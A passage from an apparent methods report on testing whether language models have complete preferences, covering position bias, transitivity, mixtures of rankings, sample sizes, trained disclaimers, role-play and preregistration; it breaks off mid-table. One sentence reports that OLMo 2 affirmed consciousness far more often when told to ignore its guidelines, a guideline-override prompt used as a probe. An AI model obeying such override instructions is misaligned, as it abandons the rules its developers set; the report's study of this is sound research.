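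The models did much worse when the researchers changed things that shouldn't matter. In one test, both portfolios were identical, so an unbiased model would give each letter a probability of one half. On an index where 1 means an even split and 0 means always the same letter, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. In another test, the researchers added a third portfolio worse than both others. This should not change the odds between the original two, but Gemma 4 31B scored 0.12, which corresponds to a 15-fold change in the odds. So if a model's answer changes with the menu of a mug, $2.50 or $3 described earlier, the change may have nothing to do with whether the model can rank a mug against money.

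Position had the most influence on close choices. Buchanan and Foster asked the open-weight models each question with the options in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times.

| Type of choice | Position decided |
|---|---|
| One portfolio is better on both counts | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Two portfolios of about equal estimated utility | 42% |

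Tests for endowment effects and incompleteness rely on close choices, so they are especially exposed to this bias.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can remove much of the position bias by comparing the scores in the two orders. Suppose A leads B by 6 points when A is the money, and by 4 points when A is the mug. Half the difference, 1 point, is the model's lean toward the money, and half the sum, 5 points, is its bias toward the first position. At a temperature of 1, the lean alone would make the model choose the money 73% of the time. But the position bias makes it answer A almost every time in both orders, so it chooses the money only 51% of the time on average. A researcher who sees only the answers would conclude that the model has no preference.

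Each pair of options needs to be shown in both orders. *DIAL* (2026), which adds an order term to a model of paired choices, shows that this term can be separated from the items' own scores only if the order varies in a suitable way. If the money always comes first, a preference for money can't be distinguished from a preference for the first option. Correcting one set of questions with a bias measured on another is unreliable, because Qwen3 8B favored the first option in one set of portfolios and the second option in another. When Buchanan and Foster let four of the models reason before answering, the position bias grew stronger in all four.

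### Comparing three options at a time

Comparing three options in pairs can reveal more about noise than comparing two. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if x is chosen over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then x is chosen over z at least as often as the larger of those two shares. This condition holds for any model that gives each option one fixed score and adds independent errors from a single distribution.

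The model that draws an exchange rate between $2 and $5 violates strong stochastic transitivity. It always chooses $3.75 over $3.50, and it chooses $3.50 over the mug half the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires it to always choose $3.75 over the mug. It does so only 58% of the time. The 25-cent sweetener fully determines the choice between the two sums of money but raises the chance of choosing money over the mug by only 8 percentage points.

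A complete ranking can also produce this violation if the errors differ in size, for example if a model is sure what money is worth but vague about mugs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a model of choice that allows this. Each outcome has an average utility μ and its own variance σ², and

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here the option with the higher average always wins a majority, however large the errors, so majorities can't form a cycle. A mixture of rankings can produce one. Suppose a model uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

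- mug, pen, chocolate
- pen, chocolate, mug
- chocolate, mug, pen

The mug then beats the pen, the pen beats the chocolate, and the chocolate beats the mug, each two times in three.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested for such patterns in seven open-weight models. The models compared every pair of 50 items in four tasks. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The models saw every pair in both orders and in four versions of the prompt, with random letters labelling the options.

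To test transitivity, Chawla and colleagues ranked the items by their average share of wins and measured how far each set of three fell short of the strong condition. Some shortfall would occur by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two items' average shares, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly all cases, the real answers violated the condition significantly more than the simulated ones. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

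Wording and order don't explain the excess violations. The researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order, and the excess remained significant in all eight, though its typical size ranged from almost zero to about 0.09 on a probability scale.

The test rejects only a single ranking with independent errors from one distribution, which is what Chawla and colleagues mean by "random utility". A ranking with uneven or correlated errors could still explain many of the violations. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) uses "random utility" more broadly and notes that models in this broader class can fail even the weakest form of stochastic transitivity.

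### How many rankings does a model have?

Chawla and colleagues next fitted a mixture of rankings to the answers. In their model, each answer first picks a component k with probability πₖ. The component then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses by its own scores θ:

P(i over j) = αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))

The coin toss allows for models that write that they are picking at random. The researchers then calculated an effective number of components, which is 2 when two rankings are equally common and about 1.4 when one of the two accounts for 90% of answers. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well.

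| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

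The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. It allowed at most five components. In simulations, the method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, so component counts near five are the least reliable.

The factual tasks show that a model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its components and 41st in the most common one. Denver is 19th in the country, and population is a matter of fact, not preference. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. A model could be confused about mugs in the same way, for example if it sometimes treats "mug" as a cheap promotional item and sometimes as handmade pottery. Describing the mug fully should reduce this kind of variation.

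In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the count is 1.00 even though the same answers failed the transitivity test. Something other than a mixture must have caused those violations, and uneven errors are an obvious candidate. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated errors from several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the components exist inside the models.

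### A mixture of rankings is not incompleteness

A mixture resembles incomplete preferences because both contain several utility functions that rank some options differently. But incomplete preferences rank one option above another only when all the functions do. In a mixture, a single function determines each choice, and each function has a definite probability of being used.

As a result, a mixture doesn't produce an endowment effect on its own. If a model draws the mug's value uniformly between $2 and $5 for each trade, its median selling and buying prices are both $3.50. It would sell a mug for $3 a third of the time and buy one for $4 a third of the time. One time in nine it would do both and lose a dollar, whereas an agent that keeps what it has when undecided would refuse both trades.

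The answers should also differ when the model can say it doesn't know. A mixture would rank the mug higher in some conversations and the money higher in others, with apparent confidence, while a model that can't rank the two should say it doesn't know. A model might do both, so a researcher should report how often its definite rankings contradict one another and how often it says it doesn't know.

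### Three meanings of "completeness"

Published scores for completeness measure different things. Buchanan and Foster score the probability that a model's answer is one of the letters on the menu. Llama 3.1 70B scores only 0.76, but stray formatting before the letter can lower this score as easily as a refusal can. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness. They asked 23 models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes and found that larger models answered with more confidence and were more consistent across variations of the same comparison. This report has so far used completeness in a third sense, the ability to rank any pair, with exact ties allowed.

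| What the model does | Answers on the menu | Same choice in both orders | Can rank the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the mug and always picks it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mildly prefers the mug but always answers A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is exactly indifferent and always answers A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can't rank the two and always answers A | Yes | No | No |
| Can't rank the two and cautiously takes the money | Yes | Yes | No |
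| Prefers the mug but answers in a full sentence | No | Depends on how the researcher reads it | Yes |

Neither of the first two scores identifies the models that can't rank the pair. The cautious model even gets the maximum score on both. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) adds to the confusion by calling preferences complete as long as the agent gives exactly one response, even if that response is "indecisive".

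### Does answering "A" both times mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models express indifference by choosing based on the order of the options. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A in both orders, picking whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They also found that utility models predicted the answers better when the answers were averaged over the two orders, which counts "always A" as an even split.

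Buchanan and Foster's identical portfolios show that models do often fall back on position when nothing else distinguishes the options. But a model that falls back on position isn't necessarily indifferent. The better predictions don't establish that it is, because an even split would also fit a model that can't rank the options or has only a slight lean. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Davidson and Marschak's 1959 warning that reading every inconsistent choice as indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive."

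A sweetener provides a better test. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car, and the car over $2,900, in both orders. The published sums are too far apart to show whether it does. Its answers might depend on order only very close to $3,000, or over almost the whole range from $1,000 to $10,000.

If the model still answers A in both orders at $3,100 and $2,900, it isn't simply indifferent at $3,000, but position bias may be outweighing a preference. The researcher can check this by offering a choice between $3,000 and $3,100 in both orders. If the model always takes $3,100, then a $100 difference is enough to overcome position bias when both options are money. The fact that $100 doesn't overcome it when one option is the car is then some evidence of incomparability, although uncertainty about the car could have the same effect.

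With an open-weight model, the researcher can also compare the two options' scores after removing the effect of position. If the gap between the scores grows steadily as the amount moves away from $3,000 in either direction, this suggests that the model has a single valuation and only a weak preference near it. If the gap stays near zero from, say, $2,000 to $5,000, this suggests that the model's preferences don't settle the choice, and the researcher can use the version with an opt-out to test whether the model chooses it.

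### Changing the scenario

A model can give the same answer in every sample and still be responding to the wording. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, 30 times each. They then put each question into 30 everyday situations. When asked for a random popular butterfly, OLMo 3 7B named the monarch in every sample. It also named the monarch in 93% of the situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, it said 42 in 73% of samples but in 13% of the situations.

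On average, the models favored one answer for about 53% of the questions, and only a quarter of those answers remained the favorite when the situation changed. These questions asked for a random choice, and a new situation can make a different answer sensible, so the figure for mugs could be quite different. Even so, 100 identical answers to one prompt are weak evidence of a stable preference.

In OLMo 3 7B, favorites that survived rewording rose only from 9.8% of questions after pretraining to 12.6% at the end of training, while those that did not survive rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Later training is therefore a plausible source of an endowment effect that appears only in some wordings. If the model's pretrained version is public, a researcher can check whether it shows the effect.

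Mazeika and colleagues found more stability, with GPT-4o's rankings of outcomes correlating strongly across seven languages, several phrasings and different option labels. However, a ranking of very different outcomes can stay much the same even when choices between similarly valued outcomes change. Estimates of how strong a preference is can also change a lot. When Buchanan and Foster replaced their sentences with a compact list, their estimate of Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, or almost none.

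Templates for an endowment test should therefore vary the situation as well as the words. The mug might come from a raffle in one template and from an employer in another, as long as the versions with and without ownership are otherwise identical within each template.

### How many answers and how many templates?

Suppose a model keeps the mug 60% of the time under one condition and 50% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent answers needed in each condition is roughly

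n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.5, this gives about 385 answers per condition. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so a researcher should plan for about 390. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about four times as many. The test with expired passes compares two differences, one for the model's own pass and one for Sam's, so detecting a 10-point gap between them takes about 785 answers in each of four conditions.

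These formulas assume independent answers. A hundred samples from one template reveal a lot about that template, but little about how the model would answer other wordings. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this problem. It is the share of the total variance in answers that comes from differences between templates. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies a standard correction from survey research, in which m answers per template inflate the variance of an average by

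1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 templates, 100 samples each and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 2,000 answers then carry as much information as about 96 independent ones. If the model keeps the mug half the time, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 2 points for 2,000 independent answers.

More samples from the same templates would hardly help, because when ρ = 0.2, 20 templates can never be equivalent to more than 20/0.2 = 100 independent answers. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) describes a similar ceiling for correlated human ratings, where the number needed can become infinite. The next table shows how to reach the equivalent of 390 independent answers at the same ρ.

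| Samples per template | Templates needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 5 | 141 | 705 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 82 | 8,200 |

An assumed correlation of 0.2 may be too low. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, which made its 2,400 answers equivalent to 407 independent ones. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation between a model's repeated ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings were equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. At temperature zero, repeated answers are nearly identical. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values with 225 short scenarios, calculates that treating its 6,750 runs as independent would make standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

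Using every template in both conditions is much more efficient. Some templates make a model choose the mug more often whether or not it owns one, and this tendency cancels out when the researcher compares the two conditions within each template. As *Who Gets Named* points out, the usual correction would then go in the wrong direction. Only the variation across templates in the *difference* between conditions matters.

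*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest effect that such a design can reliably detect. With 20 templates, and differences that have a standard deviation of 15 points, it is

(2.09 + 0.86) × 15/√20 ≈ 9.9 points

Doubling the number of templates lowers this to 6.8 points. Increasing the samples per template in each condition from 100 to an unlimited number, without adding templates, would lower it only to about 8.7. The templates must differ reasonably from one another, since 40 light rewordings of one story may behave more like a single template.

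### Earlier answers in the same conversation

Repeating a question in one conversation creates a further problem, because the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how strongly these answers affect later ones. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then either told it what another model had supposedly answered or gave it no advice, and asked it to answer again. In half of the conditions, they hid its first answer by replacing it with "xx".

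Across all types of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer and 13.1% of the time when it could. When it could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer. Asking a question a hundred times in one conversation may therefore provide little more evidence than asking it once.

An earlier step in a conversation can influence a model more when the model took that step itself. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models clearly irrelevant search results. The models failed to reject the results more often when the conversation showed the model making the search than when it presented the same results as outside information.

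A model's tendency to repeat its previous answer can look like incomparability in a list of prices. Suppose a model values a mug at $3.50, and seeing its previous answer adds 50 cents to the value of whichever option it chose. It will keep choosing the mug until rising offers reach $4, and keep choosing the money until falling offers reach $3. A researcher who runs both lists might conclude that the model can't rank the mug against any sum from $3 to $4.

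If a model chooses a mug and then refuses to swap it, it may just be repeating its earlier choice, which can look like an endowment effect. A random draw should therefore decide which item the model gets. Starting a new conversation for each offer also helps, but trading simulations need a continuous history. For these, the researcher should run many separate sessions, vary the order of the offers, and count each session, not each trade, as one independent observation.

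## When models are trained to say they have no preferences

A model may answer "I don't know how I rank the two options" to every offer in a test, even when the choice is between a mug and the same mug plus 25 cents. Developers can cause this by training the model to say that it has no preferences, opinions or feelings. Such a model may still rank the options consistently when it acts, so a researcher needs to check these answers before counting them as evidence of incomplete preferences.

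### Where the disclaimers come from

Šekrst (2026) traced disclaimers of this kind through the training of OLMo 2 1B in *Who Put the I in AI?* AllenAI, which developed this small model, released versions from each stage of training. After pretraining, AllenAI fine-tuned the model on example dialogues and then on pairs of answers, one marked as better. The table shows roughly how often three phrases occur per billion tokens of each kind of text.

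| Phrase | Pretraining text | Example dialogues | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have personal opinions" | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |

The model's own answers changed along with the text. Šekrst asked it directly about ten aspects of inner life, such as consciousness. It claimed to have them in 30% of answers after pretraining, 25% after the dialogues, 12% after the pairs of answers and 8% in the released version.

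Developers reward a model for saying it has no preferences without inspecting its internal states, so the model learns to say this whether or not it is true. Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Preferences, at least in the sense that matters here, are easier to check because they show up in choices.

A model's denial that it has preferences may also mean only that it doesn't want anything, and such a model could still take $6 over a mug every time. The opt-out should therefore refer to ranking the options, as in the four-answer prompt given earlier, rather than to wanting or enjoying them.

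Models vary widely in how often they deny having preferences. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, asked 115 models, about 40 times each, what creative writing prompt they would choose "purely for your own enjoyment". They denied having preferences in 11% of conversations overall, but models in the Qwen 3.5 family did so in 82% to 95%. Denial rates also depend on the question. GPT-5.1 gave a denial only 5% of the time when asked to choose a prompt, but 85% of the time in a later survey about what its thinking had been like.

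DeTure claims that the major AI companies agree that models should deny having preferences. The study doesn't establish this, because it examines only the models' answers, and most of the models rarely issued denials. Anthropic's published guidance doesn't fit the claim either. According to Šekrst, Anthropic says in its 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, that it is uncertain whether Claude is conscious or has moral status, and it asks the model to stay uncertain instead of asserting or denying either. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records their preferences. But a model trained to be uncertain about its own nature might, for the same reason, answer "I don't know" when asked about a mug in these tests.

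### Two ways to misread the answers

If a model has learned to say it has no preferences, a researcher who counts every opt-out as incomparability will conclude that its preferences are incomplete, whether or not they are. Removing the opt-out produces an answer to every question, but the researcher may then mistake a habit or a guess for a preference.

Both errors are possible in the data that Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues report in *Mind the Gap* (2026). They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where such values conflict. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

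When these answers were available, models declined to rank between 48% and 100% of the pairs of values. Not all of these refusals should count as incomplete preferences, because someone who can rank any particular mug against any particular pen may still say "it depends" when asked whether mugs are better than pens.

The forced answers were also misleading. When Llama 3.1 405B had to rank every pair of values, its stated ranking correlated at only about 0.2 with the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas. When it could decline to rank some pairs, the correlation rose to about 0.7, so many of its forced comparisons probably didn't reflect a stable ranking. For many models, the correlation fell to zero or below when they could also decline to choose in the dilemmas. This is weak evidence of inconsistency, because Mahajan and colleagues excluded the declined choices, which left few to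 analyze.

Five checks help avoid both errors. The simplest ones should come first, because if a model fails them, its later results are hard to interpret.

### Offer the opt-out where the answer is known

The researcher starts by offering the opt-out where one option is plainly better. Suppose a model opts out of 60% of choices between a mug and the same mug plus 25 cents, and 90% of choices between a mug and $3.50. Call these rates d and t. If the disclaimer is equally likely in both cases, the model opts out for some other reason in a share q of the remaining choices between the mug and $3.50, where

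q = (t − d)/(1 − d) = (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75

Incomparability could be that other reason. If both rates were 60%, q would be zero and the opt-outs would not be evidence of incomparability. If the rates were 95% and 97.5%, q would be 0.5, but its margin of error would be about 37 percentage points even with 400 independent answers to each question. The researcher would then need a different wording or model.

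A model can also opt out too rarely. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a user's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the user would prefer. Suppose the user ranks a mug first, then a pen, a chocolate bar and a notebook. That ranking doesn't settle whether the user would prefer the mug and notebook to the pen and chocolate bar, because the first bundle contains both the best item and the worst.

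The models recognized in only 0% to 20% of cases, depending on the model and the type of ranking, that such questions had no definite answer. They nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained 20. They usually didn't mention that this was an assumption. When the ranking settled the question, they were almost always right. Two of the models did no better when the researchers described the user's tastes in ordinary sentences about food.

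These questions show that a model can fill a gap in a ranking with a rule of its own and give no sign of it. If a model never opts out on questions like these, its not opting out of a choice between a mug and money is weak evidence that it can rank the two. The questions are about a user's preferences, so they don't show whether the models' own preferences are complete.

Listing an opt-out among the possible answers can help, but it can also cause new errors. In another task, Hosseini and colleagues gave the models 150 comparisons among 100 items, such as "mug over pen" and "pen over chocolate", and asked whether the user preferred one item to another. A chain of comparisons gave the answer for some pairs, but where there was no chain, the right response was that the information didn't settle it. The table shows how often each model was right.

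| Model | No chain, open answer | No chain, opt-out listed | Chain, open answer | Chain, opt-out listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

When the opt-out was listed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always recognized when there was no answer, but it also missed most of the answers that existed. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B did well when there was no answer partly because they stopped searching too early. The known-answer questions should therefore be about as hard as the real ones and use the same list of answers. A model that ranks a mug with 25 cents above the same mug alone may still opt out of harder comparisons it could have worked out.

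### Choosing for itself, for a user and in a role

The researcher next asks the model to choose for itself, to choose for a user called Dana, and to play the part of Dana. If the prompt doesn't describe Dana's tastes, the model may opt out just because it lacks that information. It is better to use two descriptions with known answers, one where a mug is worth exactly $3 to Dana and one where Dana can't rank a mug against any sum between $2 and $5.

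If the model handles both descriptions correctly but opts out of every choice for itself, it probably has a disclaimer that applies only to itself. If it also opts out of every choice for Dana, it may be avoiding advice or choices in general. If it opts out for itself only between $2 and $5, a blanket disclaimer doesn't explain the pattern well, and incomparability becomes more likely.

A model's choices can also differ between these versions for reasons unrelated to disclaimers. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide a sum of money with another player, whose only options were to accept the offer or leave the model with everything. A player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Some prompts addressed the model as the player who divides the money, some told it to play "Player A", and some asked it to advise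 Player A. The table gives the estimated share offered when the prompt didn't ask for reasons.

| Model | Advising Player A | Addressed as the player | Playing Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |

Mistral Small 3.1 recommends keeping nearly everything, but it gives away almost half when it is the player. We can't tell from these figures which answer is its real preference. It may have learned that good advice serves the client and that a decent player shares. The gap between a model's buying and selling prices could change similarly when the model moves from trading to advising.

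Cook and colleagues also tried to steer the models. Detailed personas had little effect on most of them, except Gemma 3, where differences between personas accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in offers. Redescribing the game as a currency trade had a more reliable effect, moving offers toward zero. Adding a vector to the models' internal activations moved offers toward self-interest or equal shares, depending on the vector's sign. In a longer job-search problem, the models' choices were less consistent and harder to steer. A change in a model's answer under steering therefore isn't evidence that the model already held the preference expressed in the new answer.

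### Does role-play reveal a preference or create one?

Suppose a model opts out when it chooses for itself, but switches firmly from the mug to the money at $3 when it plays Dana, a character whose tastes the prompt doesn't state. The role may have removed the model's disclaimer and revealed a preference that training had suppressed. Or the switch at $3 may reflect the character's preferences rather than the model's.

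Some evidence suggests that trained denials can hide information. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that training models to affirm rather than deny having internal states made four of five models better at detecting such states. The different characters a model plays also seem to share some internal mechanisms. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B favored when it had no role. The probe also helped predict what the model favored when it played other characters. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction changed the choices of all six characters tested.

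But the characters didn't share a ranking. When Gemma 3 played an evil character, its ranking of tasks was weakly and negatively correlated with its usual one (−0.15). Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference that persisted across all the characters. Šekrst's results also suggest caution. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, OLMo 2 described a human life in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and jogs in the park. When asked whether it was conscious, it said yes in 2 of 25 answers, but in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. That instruction invites a different answer, so the change doesn't show that the second answer is more honest.

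It is safer to assume that a choice the model makes while playing a role reflects the character's preference. To argue that it reflects the model's own preference, a researcher would need to find the same price range across many unrelated characters and show that this range predicts what the model does without a role. Agreement among the characters isn't enough, because the model may be repeating what people usually pay for a mug in every role.

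### Compare earlier versions and read the probabilities

If the developer has released the pretrained version of a model, the researcher can test whether later training produced the opt-outs. A pretrained model continues text instead of answering questions, so the researcher can write the offer as a questionnaire with the last answer missing and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

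If the pretrained version switches firmly at $3 and the released version opts out at every price, later training probably caused the opt-outs. If both versions are undecided between $2 and $5 and choose firmly outside that range, later training is unlikely to have caused the indecision. However, a firm choice by the pretrained version doesn't reveal a hidden preference in the released model, because the pretrained version may be continuing the questionnaire as a typical person would, and later training can change what a model prefers as well as what it says.

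Leaving out the chat format, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, can also weaken a disclaimer. The released OLMo 2 claimed to have an inner life in 8% of its answers to direct questions with the format and 32% without it, close to the pretrained version's 30%. Researchers should therefore report which format they used, since a missing marker could change the rate of opt-outs more than new wording would.

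With an open-weight model, the researcher can also look at the answers that the disclaimer crowds out. Let A be the mug, B the money and D the opt-out. At a temperature of 1, the share of A among the answers that rank one option higher is

P(A)/[P(A) + P(B)] = 1/[1 + exp(z_B − z_A)]

This formula doesn't include the score of D, the opt-out. If the model gives D a probability of 90%, A 2% and B 8%, the money gets 80% of the probability on A and B, the answers that rank one option higher. Training that only raised D's score would leave this figure unchanged.

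The researcher can then track how the share changes with price, after correcting for the order of the options. If it moves quickly from nearly all mug to nearly all money around $3, the model probably has a definite way of choosing despite the disclaimer, which could be a complete ranking or a rule for completing an incomplete one. If the share stays near one half from $2 to $5, incomparability is more plausible. This method works less well if later training also changed the scores of A and B. If a model reasons before it answers, the probabilities depend on the reasoning it has just written, so the researcher should average them over many runs.

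### Compare what the model says with what it does

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing their answers to general questions with their decisions in specific scenarios. For example, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told the model that it controlled a runaway trolley.

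In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the trolley is still hypothetical, so a model's decision about it is just another statement. They instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then begin the one they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer. All 20 tended to avoid requests for recommendations and ethical judgments, and nearly all favored questions that invited the kind of abstract reflection they produce when free to write about anything.

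These choices are a good reason not to take disclaimers at face value. A Qwen 3.5 model was among the 20 models, and models in that family were among the most persistent deniers in DeTure's study. Gilg and colleagues also found that Qwen 3.5 122B chose regularly enough that a probe could predict the values the model placed on new tasks, with a correlation of 0.94. Models that say they have no preferences can therefore make very consistent choices. But a consistent ranking of many tasks doesn't rule out that particular pairs are incomparable, and Wang and colleagues didn't let their models decline to choose.

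A researcher can ask the model whether it prefers one of two tasks, let it choose one or leave the choice to a random draw, and then have it do the resulting task. The researcher then repeats the choice with one task made slightly better.

| What the model says | What it does | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | Picks the same task in both orders and rarely uses the draw | It has a preference, and the statement is a disclaimer |
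| No preference | Uses the draw until one task is slightly better, then picks that task | It is indifferent |
| No preference | Keeps using the draw when either task is slightly better | It can't rank the tasks, if it passed the earlier checks |
| A definite preference | Often picks the other task | Its statements are a poor guide to its choices |

A shorter task isn't always better. Wang and colleagues found that models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. So the researcher should first check that the model prefers the improved task to the original.

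Stated preferences can also fail to guide a model's choices even when they are included in its instructions. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it moved the Claude models' choices further away.

Models' reports about losses also differ from their choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When the models rated each outcome separately, eight of the nine with later training generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but rated equal losses only about half as strongly. If it chose according to these ratings, its λ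 for such sums would be about 0.5.

When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, most of the asymmetry disappeared, with estimates of λ ranging from 0.88 to 1.59. A model's own ratings did not predict its choices reliably better than the money alone. Asking a model how bad it would feel to lose a mug is therefore a poor way to measure loss aversion in its trades.

Later training may not be the main cause of the asymmetry. A pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B also rated a £5 gain more intensely than a £5 loss (about 41 points versus 32), though Marks and Vollberg treat this result as preliminary. When they had two of the other models rate all the gambling outcomes together, the asymmetry vanished in one and slightly reversed in the other. The reversed price gap in Qwen3-4B may also come from judging items separately, because Tak and colleagues asked it to price one object at a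 time. If so, the gap should shrink when the model has to accept or refuse actual trades.

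## A complete test of one model, worked through with numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a language model won't sell a mug for less than $5 or buy one for more than $2. The tests work best in a fixed order, starting with the simplest checks. The figures below for the mug, the choosers, the two models and the budget are invented. Figures from published studies appear with the study's name.

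### Writing the plan first

A model answers in seconds, so a researcher can easily try many versions of a test and report only the one that worked. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) measured how much this could matter for anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on an estimate, by running 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-cleaning rule. On an index where people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1.

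Vaccaro therefore recommends publishing the hypotheses, exact prompts, exclusions and analysis before collecting data, along with the number of prompts tried in the pilot. The plan can branch, as long as it specifies which results lead to each branch. Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because nothing else discourages researchers from searching for the result they want. Some economists object that preregistering such experiments is pointless.

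Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering a study and then running it on the first eligible model released afterwards. In two tasks with no real effect, settings that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next in about 73% of cases. This method works well for claims about language models in general, but less well for claims about a single model, because a different result on the next model may reflect a real difference between the two models.

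Here the researcher can hold back templates instead. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) similarly used 8 items for development and 32 others for the results in its test of status quo bias. The researcher writes 25 templates, refines the wording on five of them and keeps the other 20 for the test.

### The order of the tests

Each condition uses 20 pairs of options. Eleven compare the mug with sums of money from $1 to $6, in 50-cent steps. Four compare it with $3 or $4, with 25 cents added to either the mug or the money. The last five are the known-answer checks described earlier, such as a choice between a mug and the same mug plus 25 cents.

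| Stage | Conditions | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
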